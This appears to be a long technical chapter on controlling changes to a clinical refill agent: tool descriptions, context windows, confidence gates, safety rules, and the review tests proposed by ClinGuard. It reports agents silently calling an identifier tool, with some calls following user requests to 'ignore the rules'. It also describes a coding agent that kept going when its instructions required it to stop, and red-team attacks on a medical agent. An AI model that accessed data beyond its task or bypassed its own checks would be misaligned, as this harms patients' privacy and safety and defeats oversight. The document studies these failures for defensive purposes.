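An agent that uses a vendor's remote tool may download the tool's description each time it runs. The vendor can then change what the model reads without any change to the clinic's software. This is a schema change even if the vendor doesn't announce it.

Changes to public tools are common, though a hospital's suppliers are presumably more careful. In the version histories of 515 MCP servers, Liu and colleagues found that developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and removed another 22.1%. Among the remote servers they monitored for 12 weeks, the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0%.

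The edits can look trivial. In one example from the benchmark, a train-ticket tool accepted a station's name or code, and the new description added that another tool could look up the code. That addition might lead an agent to make an extra call. A medication tool's description could gain a similar hint about where to look up a drug's code.

The clinic can fingerprint the whole tool list, as it does its prompts, and pause the agent or send its requests to the pharmacist when the fingerprint changes. Keeping the agent on an old copy of a tool's description is less safe, because the vendor may have changed the parameters too. The fingerprint won't detect a back-end change, so the clinic still needs live test calls.

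### From reading to writing

A tool can gain write access to records without any edit to its name or description. An administrator might widen the permissions of the agent's account, perhaps to fix an unrelated problem. The record system would then accept requests it used to reject.

Write access should count as a new capability even if the agent has never tried to write anything. It can move an agent from recommending to acting on the scale from Ye and colleagues, which calls for tests of how safely the agent uses tools and whether reviewers can audit its actions. Good results on reading are weak evidence about writing, since the untrained model in *Cura 1T* often identified the right action and still wrote a faulty entry. The server rejected those entries, but it would probably accept a correctly formatted entry for the wrong dose.

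Test environments already separate read access from write access. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) lists nine tools that read records and three that write them. *HealthCraft* (2026), a simulated emergency department, has 12 read-only tools and six that change records, plus others for calculations and for multi-step tasks such as discharge. A clinic could do the same by giving each write action its own tool and account, so that someone has to add a visible new tool before the agent can write. Gerlach and Fischer go further with a gateway that will not load any configuration that allows writing. That would be too strict for an agent that has to send renewals, but it would suit the laboratory tool, which never needs to change a result.

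## Changes to what the agent can see

A read-only laboratory tool can return two years of a patient's results or only the latest one. Changing that range changes the agent's context visibility (what it can see when it makes a decision).

The effects of changing what the agent can see can look like those of a prompt or tool change. Suppose the refill agent renews a thyroid drug despite an abnormal blood test. Someone may have deleted the instruction to check the test or removed the laboratory tool. Or a date filter may have left the result out, even though the instruction and the tool are unchanged.

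### Settings that control visibility

A clinic can choose which record types and fields the agent can see, such as diagnoses, allergies and free-text notes. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) tested a model on the coded records of 277 British patients, without free-text notes. The model got every medication issue and remedy right for only 46.9% of patients. The clinician who graded it saw the same coded records, so he or she could not have caught problems that appeared only in the notes. A clinic that removes a field should have someone compare the agent's decisions with the full record.

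The look-back period sets how old an entry in the record can be before the software leaves it out. If what remains is still too long, the software may search an index of its passages and give the model only the highest-ranking ones. Staff can change what the index contains, how many passages the model gets, or how strongly the ranking favours recent passages.

Truncation cuts off text that exceeds the model's limit. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), models with a limit of 8,192 tokens did much worse on longer records, while the performance of several others barely changed. Switching to a model with a smaller limit can therefore hide part of a chart even if nobody edits a context rule.

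Some agents also keep memories of earlier encounters, often as summaries. If a summary leaves out why a doctor stopped a drug, the agent may never learn the reason, even though the original note is still in the chart. Finally, an administrator can change which records the agent's account has permission to open.

### How much history to include

Hiding records from the agent can remove a fact that should have stopped a prescription, such as an allergy, but adding records gives the model more text in which to miss such a fact. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *RxEval* that even leading models sometimes overlooked patient information stated in the record when choosing drugs.

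*ObGynLongBench* (Xiang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects with 1,500 multiple-choice questions based on the real records of 976 pregnancies. Each of 17 models answered with only the relevant evidence, with that day's records, and with the full history up to that point. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 79.1% with the relevant evidence, 67.1% with one day's records and 68.7% with the full history. Every model scored lower with the full history than with the relevant evidence, by 8–23 percentage points. But 14 of the 17 scored higher with the full history than with one day's records, so cutting the history without selecting the relevant evidence can also lower accuracy.

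In practice, nobody can select the relevant evidence in advance for every request. Xiang and colleagues tested several alternatives on three models. Letting an agent search the history step by step raised average accuracy from 59.6% to 64.2%. Replacing the history with a running summary lowered it to 57.9%, with a larger drop on questions that needed evidence from different times.

The age of the evidence mattered more in *Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?* by Akinrele, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues (2026), which tested four small models on synthetic conversations based on hospital records. When Qwen3-8B received only recent admissions, it answered 83.8% of questions correctly if the evidence was in the latest few admissions and 36.1% if it was more than 20 admissions back. Searching the whole history for relevant passages and facts raised accuracy on the older evidence to 61.1%.

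Longer histories may also make models less likely to identify questions that the record cannot answer. The models were right on 14.8% of these questions with the full history and 30.7% with recent admissions. Much of this gap came from Mistral-7B, which usually failed to produce any valid answer with the full history. Excluding Mistral-7B, the figures are about 14% and 21%, and Qwen did better with the full history.

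The effect also depends on the task. *Investigating LLM Capabilities on Long Context Comprehension for Clinical Question Answering* (AlMannaa, Tseriotou and colleagues, 2025) tested a 32-billion-parameter model on questions about hospital notes. The model's written answers scored 76.0 out of 100 for correctness when it had only the relevant notes and 67.9 when it had all of them, but its multiple-choice results barely changed. On cancer records, *CliCARE* (2025) found that longer context generally improved performance. Many of these experiments used small or inexpensive models, and the performance of stronger models may drop less on long charts.

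A clinic can choose a look-back period by testing several on the same patients and finding where longer periods stop improving the results. Raviez, Wang and Delaney (2026) did this in *How Deep is the Signal?* with a model that predicts colorectal cancer from coded primary-care records. The probability that the model ranked a future cancer patient above a matched patient without cancer rose from 55.1% with two years of history to 59.0% with 18, then levelled off. Guessing would give 50%. A refill agent could need a very different period, but the same method would work.

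### The order of the same facts

Software can also change the order of the facts, for example by listing the newest results first. In *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* by Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026), reordering the same evidence changed the outcome in 29.0–52.9% of cases, depending on the model. But the models received one fact at a time and could give a diagnosis at any point, so a misleading early clue could prompt a diagnosis before the model received the rest of the evidence.

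*From Hindsight to Foresight* (2026) found that reversing a good order of facts lowered average accuracy by 26.0 points in 100 cases. That average included accuracy after each of the first six facts, so part of the drop came from useful facts arriving later. In *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026), reversing the order of the record's fields lowered diagnostic accuracy by only 1.7 points, a difference that could be due to chance. Order probably matters most for an agent that reads a chart in steps and can act before it finishes reading.

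### Cutting the look-back period from 24 months to six

The example clinic's refill agent reads 24 months of laboratory results. A staff member cuts this to six months to save money. Suppose the cut removes 3,000 tokens from the context, which the agent sends to the model five times per request. At $2 per million tokens and 1,000 requests a week, the clinic saves $30 a week.

One patient takes the drug from the creatinine example, which the agent may renew only if her clearance is at least 30 mL/min. These are her results:

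| Time before the request | Clearance (mL/min) | 24-month look-back | 6-month look-back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 months | 74 | Visible | Hidden |
| 16 months | 63 | Visible | Hidden |
| 11 months | 51 | Visible | Hidden |
| 5 months | 40 | Visible | Visible |

With the old setting, the agent can see that her clearance has been falling by about 2 mL/min a month. At that rate, it would be about 30 now and 24 by the end of a 90-day supply. The agent's confidence in renewing is 0.72, so the request goes to the pharmacist. With the new setting, the agent sees only a single result of 40. Its confidence is 0.95, and it renews the drug.

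The agent explains that the patient's latest clearance is 40 and the minimum is 30. Both statements are true, but the agent could have written the same explanation for a patient whose kidneys had been stable for years. A reviewer who reads only this output can't tell whether the agent saw the decline and dismissed it or never saw it. The prompt, model and tool list all match the baseline. To find out which results reached the model, the reviewer needs a saved copy of the context. She can then compare renewal rates under the two look-back periods, as with the two prompts in the blood-thinner case. *MedBeads* (2026) describes the general problem that missing context is hard to notice because a model can give a coherent answer from a partial record.

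The cut also causes unnecessary escalations. Many patients who need a yearly test will have had none in the past six months, so the agent will treat the test as missing. If this sends the pharmacist 60 more safe requests a week and each takes three minutes, she will spend three more hours on them, and her time costs more than the $30 saved. She would probably notice the extra work long before anyone noticed the dangerous renewals.

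A test on randomly chosen requests might also miss those renewals. If one patient in 200 has a hidden decline like this, a sample of 100 has a 61% chance of including none. The clinic should deliberately include patients in the test whose older results point to a different decision than their latest result does.

Averages can make such a cut look harmless. *HADRec* (2026), a system that recommends drugs, uses only a patient's three most recent earlier visits. In its data, 89.0% of patients had three or fewer hospital stays and lost no visits. The rest, presumably those with the most complicated histories, lost more than a third of their visits on average. The paper argues that the discarded visits are too old to help much in predicting current drugs, which may be true on average, but an old allergy can still matter.

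The clinic could save most of the money more safely if ordinary code calculated the 24-month trend and the model received that trend along with the latest result of each required test and its date.

### Minimum-necessary access

Giving an agent more records also exposes more private information. HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, generally requires organisations to use only the minimum information necessary for a purpose. This requirement exempts treatment, so it might not apply to a refill agent. A clinic can still adopt a stricter rule that the agent opens a record only if the task needs it. The refill agent can judge a kidney result without knowing the patient's address or passport number.

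*Accessed, never disclosed* (Lee, Banerjee and Lee, 2026) tested whether agents would follow such a rule. The study used 100 synthetic patient records containing traceable fake identifiers. The agents had one tool for identifiers and two for clinical information. Five tasks, such as judging the stage of kidney disease, needed no identifiers, while four others, such as looking up a record number, did. The researchers combined these tasks with seven ways of making the request and four system prompts, and ran 374,000 trials across five models.

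A trial counted as silent access if the agent called the identifier tool for a task that didn't need it and no fake identifier appeared in the answer. The silent access rate is the share of such trials among all trials of the five tasks that didn't need the tool. Someone who checked only the answers would miss all of these cases.

Claude Opus 4.8 never called the identifier tool unnecessarily. GPT-5.5 did so in 20.9% of trials when the prompt told it to gather everything, in 0.5% with an ordinary prompt, and never with either of the two prompts that restricted access. The other three models (DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-OSS-120b and Qwen3.6-Plus) had silent access rates of 5.8–29.4% with the gather-everything prompt and 1.1–6.2% with the strictest policy. This comparison overstates the policy's effect because the gather-everything prompt encouraged access.

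Under the strictest policy, all the remaining silent access came from requests in which the user told the agent to ignore the rules or claimed that someone had approved every tool call. The unnecessary calls did not clearly improve the answers. Restrictions also had a drawback: with the milder one, Opus skipped 15.4% of the identifier lookups that its tasks required.

Lee and colleagues then tried a separate necessity check on DeepSeek's proposed calls under the strictest policy. The check ran before the tool did and never saw the identifiers. They compared three versions:

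| Who or what made the check | Unnecessary calls allowed (of 1,356) | Necessary calls blocked (of 3,832) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek itself | 12 | 48 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 22 |
| A fixed rule based on the type of task | 0 | 0 |

Without a check, the silent access rate was 3.72%. DeepSeek's own check lowered it to about 0.02%, and the other two checks eliminated it. The fixed rule could not make a mistake in this test because it used the researchers' labels for which tasks needed identifiers. The two models received the same criterion in their instructions, so they would probably make more mistakes where the need for access was less clear.

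The experiment also separated identifiers from clinical data more neatly than a real chart does, since free-text notes often contain both. No clinician checked the task labels. The researchers ran Opus and GPT-5.5 only once each, tried the necessity check on calls from only one model, and did not test malicious instructions hidden in documents. Their text search could have missed reworded identifiers, so some access counted as silent may have been visible. The results don't show that any access would be illegal or harm a patient.

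A clinic that widens an agent's permissions should therefore compare the agent's access logs before and after the change, even if its answers stay the same. For the refill agent, the simplest protection is to withhold the identifier tool and have ordinary code add the patient's name and address to an approved renewal.

### Guidelines, renamed fields and withdrawn notes

Updating a guideline in the retrieval index counts as a change even if nobody edits the prompt. Adding the new version without removing the old one is risky. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, asked models questions whose correct answers had changed. GPT-5.5 answered 83 of the medical questions correctly without any document, but when given a single outdated document, it got 74 of those 83 wrong.

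Putting dates on the documents helped only a little, but a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model switched to the right answer in all 50 test pairs once the text stated when the old advice stopped applying. A clinic that must keep an old guideline should therefore label it with the date it was replaced and keep it out of ordinary searches. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026) lists other errors to test for, such as mixing old and new advice or giving the wrong dose.

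A health-record upgrade can accidentally change what the agent sees. Suppose it renames the "allergies" field and the agent's software still requests the old name. The model receives an empty list and may treat the patient as having no allergies. Hospitals often map their local fields to a shared standard, as Ye and colleagues describe, so the people who maintain that mapping need to know about the upgrade in advance. A schema check might not catch the fault, because an empty allergy list is normal for many patients. The clinic could instead monitor the share of patients with a recorded allergy, which would fall to zero.

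An upgrade can also remove helpful details even though every result still reaches the agent. In *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, giving the agent raw laboratory values without the flags that mark abnormal results lowered its accuracy by 2.05 points.

When a patient withdraws consent to share a note, the clinic should hide the note without waiting for a test or an approver. The withdrawal concerns one patient, so the clinic should record it in the run records of that patient's later requests. The rule for handling withdrawals is part of the configuration, and the clinic should test it in advance. The test should cover copies of the note in the search index and any summary of it in the agent's memory, since either may remain after the note is hidden.

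Hiding the note can also make a renewal unsafe. If the note describes an overdose of the tablets being renewed, the agent might send the patient another 90-day supply. The clinic could refer every request with a hidden note to the pharmacist, but she may not have permission to read it either, and the referral would reveal that the patient had hidden something. There may be no setting that protects both the patient's privacy and their safety, but a clinician can at least explain the risk when the patient withdraws consent.

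## Gate threshold changes

Cutting the look-back period raised the agent's confidence in one dangerous renewal above the gate's threshold of 0.90, so the renewal skipped the pharmacist's review. A gate threshold change moves the threshold itself, so different requests pass even if every score stays the same. Changing which score the gate uses, or setting a separate threshold for some requests, also counts as a threshold change.

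### What moving the number does

Suppose the clinic runs the agent in shadow mode for a week and the pharmacist checks all 1,000 requests, 50 of which are unsafe to renew. These are the invented results:

| Threshold | Would renew automatically | Unsafe renewals | Sent to the pharmacist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 600 | 3 | 400 |
| 0.80 | 800 | 12 | 200 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.80 would save the pharmacist 200 reviews a week, or ten hours at three minutes each, but it would also let through nine more unsafe renewals. Keeping it at 0.90 therefore requires about 22 extra reviews for each additional unsafe renewal prevented. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom and Weigang, 2026) uses this ratio to compare gates. Statistics can't determine whether preventing one unsafe renewal is worth 22 reviews. It surely is for a blood thinner, but it may not be for a mild skin cream.

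As a gate gets stricter, it usually takes more human reviews to catch each error. Brom and Weigang tested a model called Jev on 1,000 Portuguese requests to a voice assistant. Sending the 10% of answers with the lowest confidence to a person removed 32 of the 53 errors, at about three reviews per error. The next 10% took about six reviews per error, and reviewing answers beyond that 20% removed almost no more errors. Jev reported a probability of 1.00 for 728 answers, and four of those were wrong, so no threshold could have removed every error.

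If the score were an accurate probability that a renewal is safe, the clinic could calculate the best threshold. Renewing a request with confidence c has an expected cost of (1 − c) times the cost of an unsafe renewal. The agent should therefore renew only when this is less than the cost of a review, which gives

threshold = 1 − (cost of a review / cost of an unsafe renewal).

A threshold of 0.90 would then mean that an unsafe renewal is only ten times as bad as a three-minute review, and few clinicians would agree with that. But scores are often inaccurate. Only nine of the 200 requests that scored between 0.80 and 0.90 were unsafe, when accurate scores would have predicted 20–40. The clinic therefore has to count what happens at each threshold.

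A stricter gate can also let more unsafe renewals through if it gives the pharmacist too much to read. At 0.90, she receives 47 unsafe requests among 400. If she is rushed and misses 30% of them, about 14 get through, for a total of 17 unsafe renewals. At 0.80, she receives 38 among 200. If the lighter load lets her catch 95%, she misses two, and the total is 14. These catch rates are invented, so a clinic should measure its own before assuming a higher threshold is safer.

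### The same threshold with a different model

Now suppose the clinic keeps the threshold at 0.90 but switches to a model that tends to be more confident. The agent renews 780 requests, 11 of them unsafe, and sends 220 to the pharmacist. The switch has almost the same effect as lowering the threshold to 0.80, but the settings file still shows 0.90. A reviewer who checked only the threshold's history would conclude that the gate hadn't changed.

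Differences between models can be much larger than this. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (Talukder and Haque, 2026) studied assistants that decide during a conversation whether to offer a hint. Six models needed thresholds ranging from 0.205 to 0.725 to keep false alarms at 2%. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) found that four language models overestimated their own accuracy in 75–92% of conditions, while two others usually underestimated theirs. Moving to a larger model in the same family could shift the error in either direction, so the clinic can't guess which way to adjust the threshold.

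The score can also change when the software calculates or requests it differently. Some models return the probability of their chosen answer. Jev returns a rescaled version, which is 0 when all the options are equally likely and 1 when the model is certain. With two options, a probability of 0.95 becomes a confidence of 0.90, so a gate that switched to the rescaled score with the same threshold would become stricter. *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (2026) found that leaving out the options' short labels changed one model's accuracy by 6.8 percentage points. The clinic should therefore recheck its threshold after any edit that could shift the scores.

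### ClinGuard's approach to thresholds

*ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026), from Duke University, is one of the more detailed proposals for controlling these settings. It is designed for coordination work, such as finding a patient a place in a nursing facility after a hospital stay. A language-model agent proposes each action but has no permission to carry it out. Separate software checks the proposal against a frozen copy of the patient's data and the hospital's current policies, then approves it, returns it for revision, blocks it or passes it to a person. People write the checking rules, and the software doesn't learn from the agent, so it can't gradually learn to approve whatever the agent proposes.

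Many agents are not separate from the gates that check them. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) examined a coding system in which the main agent ran and judged its own checks. The agent reported undeclared file changes in 11 of 247 checks. Its instructions required it to stop each time, but it stopped only four times. Most of the 11 changes came from the researchers' own requests or the computer environment, so continuing may have done little harm. Even so, an agent that can bypass a rule is a poor safeguard for prescriptions.

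ClinGuard's default threshold is also 0.9, but it applies more narrowly than the refill clinic's, only to facts that appear solely in free text. A small model extracts each of these facts and gives it a confidence score. If the score is below 0.9, the checking software treats the fact as unknown, and an unknown fact can't lead to approval. Wu and colleagues expect thresholds of 0.95 or more for irreversible or high-risk actions and lower ones for simple administrative drafts.

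The framework divides its settings into invariants, which no local team can change, and tunables, which can vary within a declared range. The invariants are that every action that changes a record or order passes the checks, every claim points to its source, unresolved uncertainty never leads to approval, the software records every verdict, and every type of task has a named owner and an escalation route. Tunables include confidence thresholds, time limits and the risk level of a task. A safety and operations board must approve any change to a tunable, and the software rejects values outside the declared range.

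If the refill clinic declared a range of 0.88–0.97, staff could propose a threshold of 0.92, but the software would reject 0.80. The range needs as much control as the threshold itself, because a range of 0.50–0.99 would allow almost any threshold.

Wu and colleagues set a threshold in six steps:

1. Run the gate in shadow mode at 0.9 and record every verdict.
2. Collect at least a few hundred cases for each type of task and hospital unit.
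3. Ask clinicians who didn't write the rules to judge a sample that includes extra cases near the threshold.
4. Choose a threshold by weighing unnecessary alerts against missed problems, and record the reason.
5. Put it into use after a review, but return it to shadow mode if staff start getting too many unnecessary alerts.
6. Recalibrate whenever the model, the policies or the specification of the task changes.

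The last step would catch the refill clinic's more confident model. The extra borderline cases in step 3 help the clinic choose between nearby thresholds, but they make errors look more common than they are in ordinary work, so the clinic would have to correct for them when estimating its error rate. A few hundred cases may also be too few to show that a serious error is rare.

### What the bench test covered

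Wu and colleagues tested whether ClinGuard could catch five kinds of fault that they had added to proposals: a missing prerequisite, an invented policy number, a skipped checkpoint, outdated patient data, and unfinished work reported as complete. ClinGuard caught 91.1% of 1,000 faults in proposals based on synthetic patients and 87.4% of 500 in proposals based on past records of real hospital patients.

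The check caught 99–100% of every kind of fault except missing prerequisites, for which the rates were 56.5% and 37.0%. These rates were low partly because the records already lacked a required screening form, so the check often flagged them before anyone had added a fault. Adding the fault still turned a request for revision into a block in more than 90% of cases.

The test provides little evidence about whether the thresholds are any good. No proposal was approved, partly because of the missing forms, so nobody knows how often ClinGuard would correctly let a safe action through. Catching every fault isn't enough, because a gate that blocked everything would do the same. Wu and colleagues chose faults that matched the software's own checks, and they used only one model, so they couldn't test what happens after a switch to another. They also haven't calibrated the thresholds on a hospital's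 own data. Three of the researchers are named as inventors on a patent application for the system. The team plans a trial at Duke that will begin in shadow mode.

### Why a threshold can pass its test and then fail

Suppose the refill clinic promises that at most 1% of automatic renewals will be unsafe. At a threshold of 0.90, it found three unsafe renewals in 600, or 0.5%. If the true rate were 1%, the clinic would still see three or fewer about 15% of the time. The 0.5% is a point estimate, a single best guess that does not reflect this uncertainty.

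The problem gets worse if the clinic tries many thresholds and keeps the lowest one that meets the target. The observed error rate at that threshold will usually be just under 1%, and the true rate is then about as likely to be above 1% as below it.

Brom and Weigang found that thresholds chosen this way failed to give the promised accuracy in 147 of 190 evaluations. None of the evaluations was clinical. Most used requests to a voice assistant in many languages, and the others used news headlines, financial tweets, political claims and possible fake news. In each evaluation, the researchers treated a set of labelled items as the whole population. They repeatedly drew a sample, chose a threshold from it and measured the accuracy of that threshold on the full set. They counted an evaluation as a failure if accuracy fell below the promised level in clearly more than 5% of the draws.

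On average, any one threshold failed to perform as promised 29–48% of the time, depending on the model, so the result does not mean that 77% of gates fail. The 190 evaluations also overlap, because many used translations of the same requests. Even so, a failure rate of 29–48% is far too high for a gate that sends prescriptions.

The remedy is to require the lower confidence bound on accuracy to meet the target. This bound is roughly the worst accuracy still plausible given the sample. With three unsafe renewals in 600, the 95% lower bound is 98.7%, which is below the promised 99%. With six in 1,200, the observed rate is the same, but the bound rises to just above 99%. The clinic therefore needs two weeks of checking instead of one. If it found no unsafe renewals, checking about 300 would be enough.

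A method called Learn then Test applies this check to one threshold at a time, starting with the strictest, and stops at the first that fails. This prevents the clinic from trying lower thresholds until one passes by luck. The method's guarantee held in all 190 evaluations, but fewer decisions were automatic. For Jev, the average fell from 659 to 478 automatic decisions per 1,000. For the standard versions of Laya, a weaker model, it fell from 277 to 89.

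Gate thresholds can miss the risk targets they were chosen to meet. In *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026), thresholds chosen from observed error rates exceeded the permitted risk in 51.7% of settings, though the average excess was only about one percentage point. In *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (2026), a threshold of 0.70 was chosen to keep errors at or below 10% but missed that target on new cases. Using a confidence bound would have raised the threshold to 0.80 and reduced errors to 10.1%, but only 53% of decisions would have been made automatically.

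Sometimes no useful threshold exists. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), a paper on diagnosing rare diseases, recommends checking whether one does before comparing confidence scores. For example, if a model's leading diagnosis is right in 30% of cases, no threshold can make it 90% accurate on more than a third of them, because it doesn't get enough cases right. The clinic would need a better model or more information about each patient.

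A confidence bound is also reliable only if future requests resemble the test requests. Brom and Weigang found that one model's accuracy fell from 97.5% on the original set to 96.5% on new voice-assistant requests. That small drop made a 99% guarantee fail in 30% of draws, even with Learn then Test. Ordinary typing errors also broke most of the guarantees that had held for Jev and a specially trained version of Laya on clean text. If patients type their own answers, the refill clinic should leave the spelling mistakes in its test cases.

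### Thresholds in breast screening

Hospitals have more experience with thresholds in prediction tools, such as AI that reads mammograms. The mammogram tools flag images that score above a threshold, so lowering the threshold sends more images to radiologists, the opposite of what happens at the refill clinic. Studies of these tools don't involve language-model agents, but the trade-off is the same.

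In *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening*, the AI missed cancer in 36 of 318 affected breasts at the developer's recommended threshold of 10. When the threshold was lowered to 4.5, it missed 25, and its false-positive rate matched the average human reader's. *Using deep learning to assist readers during the arbitration process* is an older study of mammograms from 2011–2013. Among women whom doctors had already recalled for more tests, the AI at the chosen threshold lowered the share with a false positive from 89.9% to 62.0%, but the share of cancers found also fell, from 96.7% to 91.1%.

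A threshold that works on past images may need adjusting when a hospital starts using an AI tool. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's mammography AI on 115,973 past mammograms from Britain's National Health Service. The researchers then ran it in shadow mode on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites. Before any patient could be harmed, they learned that the new data differed enough that the threshold needed recalibration.

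Adjusting the threshold may not solve the workload problem. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* found that setting a separate threshold for each type of machine cut the number of flagged mammograms by nearly a third, but radiologists would still have had to discuss at least twice as many cases as under the current arrangement.

### Different thresholds for different patients

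A single threshold can be safer for some patients than for others. When Brom and Weigang chose a threshold for Jev using English requests, it met the 95% accuracy target in only 8 of 51 other languages. Accepted answers in English were 96.2% accurate, so a drop of just over one percentage point was enough to miss the target. A refill clinic with many Spanish-speaking patients should at least measure those patients' results separately.

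Setting separate thresholds takes a lot of data. When Brom and Weigang tried a threshold for each of 59 types of request, they had about 17 test items per type. Thresholds based on point estimates often failed to meet a promised 99%, and using a confidence bound allowed no automatic decisions. If the refill clinic gets 50 requests a week in Spanish and would renew 30 automatically, it would need about ten weeks without an unsafe renewal to support its 1% promise for this group.

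Until then, using the English threshold may expose Spanish-speaking patients to more unsafe renewals, while sending all their requests to the pharmacist makes them wait longer. If the pharmacist can keep up, pharmacist review is probably the better choice for high-risk drugs. Separate thresholds by drug are easier to justify, because wrongly renewing a blood thinner can do much more harm than wrongly renewing a skin cream.

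Adding or redefining a group, or changing a group's threshold, is a controlled change. If a patient simply moves into another group, the run record should show which threshold applied.

### Thresholds that adjust themselves

Some software moves the threshold automatically as results come in. The clinic should approve the rule that does this, the data the rule uses and the range within which the threshold can move. The software should also write a change record each time it moves the threshold.

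Adjusting thresholds automatically can help when requests change. Brom and Weigang simulated streams of 9,000 requests in which new topics appeared or some labels swapped meanings partway through. With a fixed threshold, 94–96% of later batches fell below the 95% accuracy target. Choosing a new threshold for each batch with Learn then Test reduced this to 37% when new topics appeared and 21% when labels swapped, but people had to label 302 and 572 of every 1,000 requests, respectively. Another self-adjusting method barely reduced the share of batches that missed the target.

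At 0.90, the pharmacist receives 400 requests and finds that 353 of them, or 88%, are safe. Software trained only on her decisions would treat the gate as far too cautious and lower the threshold. Its training data would leave out the three unsafe requests that the agent renewed, because she never saw them. Doctronic's feedback has the same limitation. Its reviewing physicians thought that many of the agent's escalations were overly cautious, which may be a good reason to test a looser setting but doesn't show how many unsafe renewals that setting would allow.

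To correct for this, the clinic can have someone check a random sample of the automatic renewals. If the software uses the scores as probabilities, they also need to be accurate, which good ranking doesn't guarantee. In Talukder and Haque's study, the model that was best at ranking when to offer a hint had the least accurate probabilities.

### Tightening without approval

There is a good case for letting software tighten a gate without prior approval, meaning that fewer actions go ahead without a human check. If an agent that handles prescription renewals suddenly starts approving unsafe requests, each hour spent waiting for a committee could harm more patients. If the alarm is false, the pharmacist gets more work and will probably notice the same day. ClinGuard, for example, can automatically return work to human review after near misses or unusual delays, but anyone who wants to loosen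 a threshold must test the new one in shadow mode and have clinicians review the results. Nobody has yet tried these automatic restrictions in live care.

A threshold that is too loose is harder to notice than one that is too strict. Suppose software lowers the refill clinic's threshold to 0.80, and in the first week the agent sends 800 automatic renewals, 12 of them unsafe. If someone checks a random 5% of the 800, there is about a 55% chance that none of the 40 they check is unsafe. A person should therefore review test results and approve any loosening before it takes effect.

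Tightening the gate can still do harm. If a fault sent all 1,000 requests to the pharmacist, she would need 50 hours to review them, and some patients could run out of medicine. The clinic should limit how far the software can tighten the gate on its own, alert a named person immediately and put urgent requests at the front of the queue.

Restoring the old threshold afterwards loosens the gate, so it also needs approval. If a brief laboratory outage prompted the earlier tightening, approval might take a minute, because the clinic has already tested 0.90 with the same model. If a new model prompted it, the old test results no longer apply, and the clinic has to recalibrate the gate.

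## Changes to safety rules and human-review rules

The threshold determines which requests the refill clinic's gate holds back. At 0.90, it holds back 400 a week. A separate rule requires a pharmacist to review them, and the clinic could edit that rule to have a technician review them instead, or to remove the review entirely, without changing the threshold.

Safety rules set what the agent must never or always do, and human-review rules set which actions a person checks and how. A threshold sets the value at which a rule applies. One sentence often contains both a rule and a threshold. In "stop if the blood test is more than 30 days overdue", changing 30 to 45 is a threshold change, and changing "stop" to "warn the patient" is a rule change. The difference matters mostly for testing. Staff can test the threshold change by trying every value from 30 to 45 and counting the results, but the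 rule change has no intermediate values, so they need test cases written for the new behaviour.

### Rules in prompts and rules in code

A safety rule in the system prompt works only if the model follows it. The coding agent that Abdo and Brom examined usually continued when its instructions told it to stop. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, points out that a warning in the prompt doesn't remove any of an agent's capabilities. An agent with permission to delete a database can still delete it even if the prompt forbids it.

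A rule in code avoids this problem. An outside team that attacked Doctronic's agent found potential vulnerabilities, but the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reports that "hard stops" prevent the agent from dispensing controlled substances. If those stops are in code, a patient who persuades the model to dispense one still can't get it. Such checks also take almost no time. In a load test of ClinGuard, the Duke system that checks an agent's proposals, Wu and colleagues measured a median of 27 seconds for the model to write a proposal and 13 milliseconds to check it against the rules.

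Code can check only what it can compute. A faulty rule in code also fails the same way each time, whereas a model that ignores a rule in the prompt tends to do so only occasionally. The Boston lead-screening alert was a rule in code, and it failed for every child for 850 days.

Moving a rule between the prompt and the code is therefore a change, even if the wording stays the same. Suppose 20 patients a week ask the clinic to renew a blood thinner after a recent stomach ulcer. If the model follows the prompt's rule against this 98% of the time, it wrongly renews about 21 prescriptions a year. A programmer then moves the rule into code, which checks the diagnosis list and catches every ulcer on it. If 15% of the ulcers appear only in doctors' notes, the code misses three a week, or 156 a year. Keeping the rule in both places would reduce wrong renewals to about three a year, provided the two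 kinds of failure are independent. So it is usually better to add the code and keep the rule in the prompt.

The opposite change, deleting the code that enforces a rule because the prompt already contains it, is easier to overlook because a comparison of the prompts shows no difference. Once the code is gone, nothing stops the model when it fails to follow the prompt.

### Loosening and tightening

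An edit loosens a rule if it lets through an action that the old rule blocked or sent to a person, and tightens a rule if it does the reverse. Most proposals for controlling agents call for more evidence to loosen a rule than to tighten it.

As with thresholds, people are slower to notice a rule that is too loose than one that is too tight. Loosening a human-review rule also removes the evidence that would show it was a mistake. For example, if reviewers stop checking prescription renewals, they also stop finding the bad ones.

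There also tends to be pressure to loosen the rules, since reviews cost money and cause delay. Utah's official position is that its agreements give companies no incentive to escalate less. But one benchmark in Doctronic's contract is the share of eligible requests that the AI approves without modification, and the easiest way to raise that share is to escalate fewer requests. The contract sets no target for this benchmark, so it is hard to say how strong the incentive is.

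The asymmetry is only a default, because tightening a rule can also harm patients. Many edits loosen a rule for some patients and tighten it for others, so staff can't always classify one just by reading it.

### ClinGuard's tests for an edited rule

ClinGuard requires the people who write a rule to supply three sets of test cases before the rule can block anything: cases it must catch ("must-fire"), legitimate cases it must let through ("must-not-fire"), and cases with too little information to decide ("must-abstain"). Every later edit is tested against all three sets and a store of past transactions. A person reviews anything the edit newly blocks. Before the edit takes effect, a named person must approve anything it newly allows.

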